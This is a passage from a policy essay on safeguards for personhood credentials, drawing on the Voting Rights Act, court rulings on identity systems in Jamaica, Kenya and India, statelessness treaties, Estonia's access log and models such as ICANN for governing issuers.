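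It is hard to say which part of the Act mattered most because all three started within months of each other. *Introduction To Federal Voting Rights Laws*, a US Justice Department guide, links the start of the rise to the federal examiners. Prior approval presumably mattered more later, since it stopped states from replacing each banned test with a new one, as Louisiana had done for years.

In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula by five votes to four, which ended prior approval in practice. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the formula relied on decades-old data. He noted that the Attorney General had objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the first decade but only 0.16% in the last decade before Congress renewed the law in 2006. Ginsburg thought the low figure showed that the law was deterring bad proposals and was still needed.

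Researchers have since tested her prediction, with mixed results. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) compared counties that had needed approval with the rest of the country. Several states quickly brought in stricter voter ID laws, but the gaps in registration and turnout between white and Black voters did not grow significantly through 2020. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for voting rights, found that the formerly covered places began to remove voters from their rolls at higher rates than elsewhere. Its later study of turnout up to 2022 found that the racial gap was growing fastest in those places. The two groups used different data and periods, and their disagreement about turnout remains unresolved. Neither found anything close to the exclusion of 1965, perhaps because Congress permanently banned literacy tests nationwide in 1975 and that ban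 is still in force.

The Act's general ban on racial discrimination in voting also survived, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in April 2026. In a case about Louisiana's election districts, the Court required evidence supporting a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that such a motive is "nearly impossible" to prove. The ruling concerns district maps and doesn't change who can register. But if courts applied the same standard to personhood credentials, a group whose applicants were refused three times as often as others would need evidence of motive in addition to the difference in refusal rates.

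### Court rulings on national identity systems

Jamaica passed a law in 2017 that would have made enrolment in a biometric identity system compulsory and punished refusal with a fine. In April 2019, before the system had started, three judges unanimously struck down the whole law, mainly for violating the right to privacy. Parliament passed a new law in 2021 that made enrolment voluntary.

In spring 2019 Kenya's government registered more than 35 million people for a single identity number, the Huduma Namba. A court had allowed this only if registration was voluntary. In January 2020 the High Court forbade the collection of DNA and home coordinates, and stopped the project until the government had proper rules for it. The judges recognised that people without documents might be excluded, but didn't think this made the system unconstitutional. The government wrote new rules and began to issue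 cards. In October 2021 the High Court declared the cards invalid because the government had never done the privacy risk assessment that a 2019 law required.

Kenya's next government replaced the project with a similar one, Maisha Namba. Judges suspended it in December 2023 and again in July 2024, but lifted each order within three months. The litigants won repeatedly and got some real changes, but they didn't stop the state from introducing an identity number.

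In India, opponents of Aadhaar first sued in 2012. The Supreme Court ruled in an interim order the next year that nobody should suffer for lacking an Aadhaar number, but officials kept adding services that required one. By the final judgment in September 2018, more than a billion people had enrolled. Four of the five judges upheld the programme and let the state require it for subsidies and tax returns. But they ended compulsory links to bank accounts and phone numbers, and barred schools from requiring Aadhaar for admission and private companies from requiring it by contract.

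Parliament amended the law within a year so that banks and phone companies could again use Aadhaar with customers who agreed. Rules made in January 2025 opened Aadhaar to more companies. The judges accepted the government's assurance that nobody entitled to benefits would lose them because a scan failed. They left it to officials to keep that promise, even though households in Jharkhand had already lost grain rations.

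Jamaica's judges stopped an ID system before anyone had joined it, while India's judges only limited one that a billion people already used. A comparison of three countries with different constitutions can't prove that timing made the difference. Still, a court that would have to cancel a billion working IDs has a strong reason to look for a smaller remedy. Opponents of a personhood credential would therefore do best to sue before services depend on it. Jamaica's constitution allows this because it lets people sue over a likely violation. Courts elsewhere may refuse to hear a case until somebody has been harmed.

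### Treaties and the Inter-American Court

Two UN conventions deal with statelessness. The 1954 convention requires states to give identity papers to stateless people in their territory. The 1961 convention requires states to grant nationality to people born in their territory who would otherwise be stateless. It also forbids states from taking away anyone's nationality on racial, ethnic, religious or political grounds, and requires that people facing the loss of their nationality get a fair hearing before a court or another independent body.

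Myanmar and Kuwait have joined neither the 1954 nor the 1961 UN convention on statelessness. The Dominican Republic signed the 1961 convention but never ratified it. Nicaragua joined both in 2013, and in 2023 it took nationality from 317 critics without a hearing. Another state that has joined the 1961 convention could sue Nicaragua at the International Court of Justice, and UN experts have urged states to do so, but the people who lost their nationality can't bring a case there themselves.

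In 2005 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled for Dilcia Yean and Violeta Bosico, two girls of Haitian descent whom Dominican officials had refused to register. Violeta had spent a school year in evening classes for adults because she had no birth certificate. The judges held that children don't inherit their parents' immigration status, and that someone who has settled in a country isn't "in transit". They ordered the state to make late registration simple and to pay the girls compensation.

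Eight years later the Dominican Constitutional Court adopted the interpretation that the Inter-American Court had rejected, and applied it back to 1929. In 2014 the Inter-American Court ordered the country to undo the effects of that ruling. Within weeks of the announcement, the Dominican court held that the country had never validly accepted the Inter-American Court's authority, because Congress hadn't approved the 1999 declaration accepting it. The Inter-American Court's judgments gave campaigners a legal argument and probably added to the pressure for Law 169-14, which was a partial remedy, but the court had no examiners to send to the registry.

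The European Union's court can fine member states, and when Poland refused to pay daily fines in a dispute over its judges, the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. People whom a member state wrongly refused an EU digital identity wallet would therefore have the backing of an outside authority with some power over that state.

### Rules for issuers of personhood credentials

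A right to enrol would need a list of acceptable evidence set by law and a deadline for the issuer's decision. If the tax office ignored the deadline, Ines would only have another ground for complaint. A stronger remedy, modelled on the federal examiners, would let a separate body enrol her. That body would need to check the tax office's record of used tax numbers so that nobody could get a credential from both.

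Prior approval could also apply to issuers. The minister's rule against foreign residents would not take effect until an independent reviewer had examined it, and Samir would keep his credential in the meantime. The US Justice Department reviewed 556,268 voting changes between 1965 and 2013, or more than 11,000 a year. To keep the workload manageable, the requirement for issuers should cover only changes to who is eligible, what evidence counts and how often people must renew.

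People who are refused need a reason and a quick appeal. Larkin and DiResta note that people still need a way to dispute mistakes even when zero-knowledge proofs limit what a credential reveals. How quick the appeal must be depends on how long tokens last. Suppose an issuer of 30-day tokens blocks people's refills on random days and tells them at once. Half of those people would get a decision before their tokens expired if appeals took 15 days, and 90% would if appeals took three days.

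Letting existing holders keep access during an appeal is easy to justify. If the office extends Ines's credential until her appeal ends, she still has only one. The case is harder when the office suspects that an applicant already has a credential, because a temporary one might give a cheat a second vote. US polling stations handle a similar doubt with provisional ballots, which officials set aside and count only after confirming that the voter was eligible.

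The bus-route forum could do something similar. The office would put the applicant's key on a provisional list, and the forum would set the vote aside under the applicant's nullifier. If the appeal succeeded, the office would move the key to the main list. A new proof from the same secret would produce the same nullifier, so the forum could count the vote without learning who cast it. But with few people on the provisional list, the applicant would be easier to identify.

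Adler and colleagues want everyone to have some form of access to vital services, and expect less exclusion if credentials unlock extra features rather than the basic service. They cite a US policy document that proposed letting people opt out of AI in some vital services and reach a human instead. A rule like this needs a limit on waiting times. If 10,000 people need a benefits counter that serves 200 a day, the last will wait 50 working days, and many will give in and enrol for a credential.

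The law could also limit who may demand a credential. Adler and colleagues ask whether services that can't require government ID should also be barred from requiring a government-issued personhood credential. Their example is India's banks, which can't make Aadhaar a condition of opening an account. Without such a rule, a bank could get around the court's protection by demanding a credential that people can get only with Aadhaar. The argument against the rule is that the credential reveals far less than an ID number, so forbidding it might leave services without a private way to stop fake accounts. That seems a good reason to let services offer the credential as one option, but it doesn't justify making it the only option.

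The issuer, the services and the keeper of the issuer list should also be separate organisations. India's UIDAI, by contrast, both issues Aadhaar numbers and licenses the companies that check them. Until the 2019 amendment, only UIDAI could start a prosecution under the Aadhaar law, so people whose data leaked through its carelessness depended on it to file a complaint against itself. But separation achieves little if one minister appoints the heads of all three bodies.

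### Estonia's access log

Audits can cover refusals as well as false credentials. An issuer could publish how many people each office refused and why, and let an outside auditor re-examine a random sample. In Estonia, citizens can also check how their own records are used. According to Larkin and DiResta, an online "data tracker" shows them who looked at their personal data, when, and why. If Ines lived there and saw that a police officer had opened her file on a Sunday night, she could ask for an explanation.

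An issuer of personhood credentials could keep a similar log of what its staff do with each enrolment record. Ines might read that office 6 refused her renewal on 14 March because her passport had expired. The log shouldn't include where she uses the credential, because the issuer shouldn't know that. The issuer could make the log harder to rewrite later by publishing a short fingerprint of it every day, each calculated partly from the one before. Changing an old entry would then alter every later fingerprint, and anyone who had saved the published ones would notice. The fingerprints wouldn't reveal actions that nobody logged, such as an administrator secretly copying the whole database.

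An issuer that deletes nearly everything after enrolment couldn't offer such a log, but it would also have less for anyone to misuse.

Diehm and Royer think Estonia's reputation is undeserved. They cite a security flaw that affected more than 750,000 ID cards and went unnoticed for three years from 2014, and the €21.5 million lost to cyber and payment fraud in 2023. These are fair criticisms of claims that the system is free of fraud, but they have little bearing on the log, which exists to catch officials who misuse their access. An attacker who exploited the card flaw would have appeared in the log as the card's owner.

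Their argument about the United States is more relevant. In 2025 staff of the new Department of Government Efficiency gained access to federal records on millions of people. Diehm writes of Elon Musk, who led the effort, that "No one stopped him". That is slightly overstated, because a federal judge restricted the department's access to Social Security data that spring, though the Supreme Court lifted the restriction in June. A log would have recorded who opened the files, but it couldn't have kept out people the government had decided to let in.

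### Who should govern issuers and lists?

*A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025) treats legal identity as less risky when a government issues it than when a private company does. The researchers work at Google and based their framework on expert review of 37 real and fictional products. Their view makes sense for passports but is less convincing for personhood credentials, because a government that refuses someone a credential can also arrest them. But voters and courts can sometimes restrain a government, whereas World's users can't vote out its managers.

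Adler and colleagues suggest that a global consortium of governments and other organisations might keep issuers honest. Their model is ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Several interest groups have seats on the council that develops its policies, governments advise through a committee, and the public can comment.

At the end of February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to disable Russia's .ru domain, and ICANN refused within days to stay neutral. The refusal is one encouraging precedent, because a list keeper would face similar requests to cut off a hostile country's issuer and everyone enrolled with it.

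The dispute over .org addresses, which many charities use, is less encouraging. In 2019 ICANN removed the cap on their price, although almost all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed this. Later that year an investment firm with links to a former ICANN chief executive offered more than $1.1 billion for the organisation that runs .org. ICANN is an independent global body, but it blocked the sale only after pressure from a state official. California's attorney general, who had authority over ICANN because it is a Californian nonprofit, urged it to reject the sale two weeks before it did so in April 2020.

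ICANN also gets most of its money from the companies that sell and manage domain names. If issuers paid for the list, its keeper would similarly be reluctant to remove the largest ones. Charging the services that use the list would create less of a conflict of interest, though large platforms might then gain too much influence.

Adler and colleagues point to the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, as an example of cooperation between countries. ICAO sets the standards for biometric passports, which allow a border officer in one country to read another country's passport. But governments control ICAO, and it has never made a state give anyone a passport. A similar body could make credentials work across borders and still not help people whose own governments refuse to issue them one.

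Another option is an independent national commission, like those that run elections in many countries. Its independence depends on who appoints its members. In March 2023 India's Supreme Court put the chief justice on the three-person panel that selects election commissioners, until parliament passed a law on the matter. That December, parliament replaced the chief justice with a minister chosen by the prime minister, which gave the government two of the three votes. In 2025 the commission, which was formally independent but led by people the government had chosen, removed millions of names from the voter rolls.

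Any of these models could be captured, so the amount of damage a captured body could do matters. A list keeper that can only add or remove issuers, for published reasons and after a waiting period, is less dangerous than one that can also order issuers to refuse particular people. An ICANN-like body with only the narrower power seems the best of these options for an international list. It should have no access to enrolment records, and someone outside it should be able to overrule it.

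### When the government controls the courts

Mississippi had to obey a stronger government, but a national government that misuses its own register usually has no such authority above it. The table shows what would remain of each safeguard if the courts and regulators did whatever the government wanted.

| Safeguard | Who has to enforce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Right to enrol, with reasons and an appeal | Courts or an independent tribunal | Almost nothing |
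| Access during an appeal | The same | Tokens already on people's phones, until they expire |
| A route without a credential | Regulators who inspect services | Services abroad, if people can reach them |
| Limits on who may demand a credential | Regulators who can fine services | The same |
| Audits and access logs | Auditors, and someone who acts on what they find | Surveys, and earlier copies of lists and logs |
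| Separate issuer, list keeper and services | Courts and competition authorities | List keepers abroad |
| Deleting enrolment records | The issuer, in advance | Everything, for data it has already deleted |

The procedural rights at the top of the table would help most with ordinary mistakes in a country with working courts, and such mistakes may well be the most common problem. Safeguards survive best when people put them in place before a government turns hostile, for example by deleting data, saving copies of published lists or enrolling with an issuer abroad.

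If outside list keepers removed a captured tax office from their lists, they would stop it from flooding foreign services with invented people, but they would also shut out the government's critics unless another issuer had already enrolled them.
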